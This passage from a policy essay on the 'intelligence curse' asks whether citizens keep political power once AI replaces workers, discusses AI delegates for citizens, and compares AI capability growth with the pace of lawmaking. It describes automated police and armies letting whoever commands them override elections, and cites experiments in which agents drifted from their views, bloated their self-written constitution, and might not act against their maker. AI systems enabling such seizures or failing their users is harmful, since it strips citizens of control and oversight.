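Norway's success is encouraging for established democracies, but it only partly tests the intelligence curse, because Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its citizens to work. No democracy has yet stopped needing most of its workers.

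### Whether votes are enough

People keep the right to vote when they lose their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies run by AI, predicts that "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Most retired people, for example, no longer work or serve in the military, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) found that Social Security gave older Americans the money and the motive to take part in politics, and that they then defended the program. People who received an income funded by taxes on AI might defend it in the same way.

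History suggests that votes have been more powerful when governments also needed people for something else. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that extending the vote did not by itself lead to high taxes on the rich. High taxes came mainly with the world wars, when governments were conscripting millions of men and people thought the rich should make a sacrifice too.

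Elections also depend on soldiers, police and officials accepting the result. A president who refused to leave office today would need thousands of them to cooperate. If AI systems did the jobs of those people, the president's success would depend largely on who could give the systems orders. Voters may therefore have more to fear from automated police and armies than from a change in who pays taxes.

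### AI tools for citizens

AI could also give citizens new ways to use their power. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political scientist Andy Hall proposes AI "delegates" that would follow council meetings for people, tell them about decisions that affect them, file public comments and track what their representatives do. There is some evidence that better-informed voters get better government. Hall cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that where newspapers covered members of Congress more closely, voters knew more about them and the members worked harder.

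Hall's own experiments show that the tools are not ready. His AI system for recommending shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its advice. Agents given repetitive work drifted away from their initial political views. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and did almost nothing else. The companies also control the agents, so a citizen couldn't be sure that an agent would file a complaint against its maker when asked.

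AI agents would make Olson's free-rider problem easier to overcome, because an agent could write to a representative in seconds and save the citizen an hour. But by Lohmann's reasoning, a representative learns little about how much the sender cares from a letter that took no effort to send. Companies could also use agents for lobbying. An agent that explained a complicated bill would probably help citizens more than one that sent letters, because the companies' lobbyists already understand the bill.

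The Intelligence Curse essays also express doubt that coordination tools will arrive before AI replaces many workers. Vergne (2026), who organizes citizen participation, wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers over how organizations use AI. He argues that these assemblies should start soon, because democratic oversight is much harder to add once AI is part of a country's infrastructure.

### The speed of law and the speed of AI

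METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute say the length of these tasks has recently doubled about every four months.

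New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq. If the four-month doubling continued over those 19 months, the tasks AI can complete would become about 25 times longer. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, with a doubling about every seven months, they would become about six times longer. The EU took over five years to go from proposing the AI Act to having enforceable duties for the most capable models.

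This comparison has several weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a model that fails half the time can't simply replace an employee. METR also considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. And the measure is weak evidence of how fast citizens are losing bargaining power, because that depends on how quickly employers replace workers and governments find other revenue, which could take much longer.

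Governments can also act faster than legislatures. The Commerce Department stopped the release of two models in June 2026 without a new law. Legislatures also don't need to rewrite a law for every model, because a law that requires an audit of each new system can apply to models nobody had imagined when it passed.

*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but a government that later lost that incentive could repeal the tax. The tax's defenders would have the advantage that Baumgartner and his colleagues found for existing policies in Washington. Colorado's legislature still replaced the state's AI Act before it took effect, though, and the five companies in the example would have $270 billion a year to gain from repeal.
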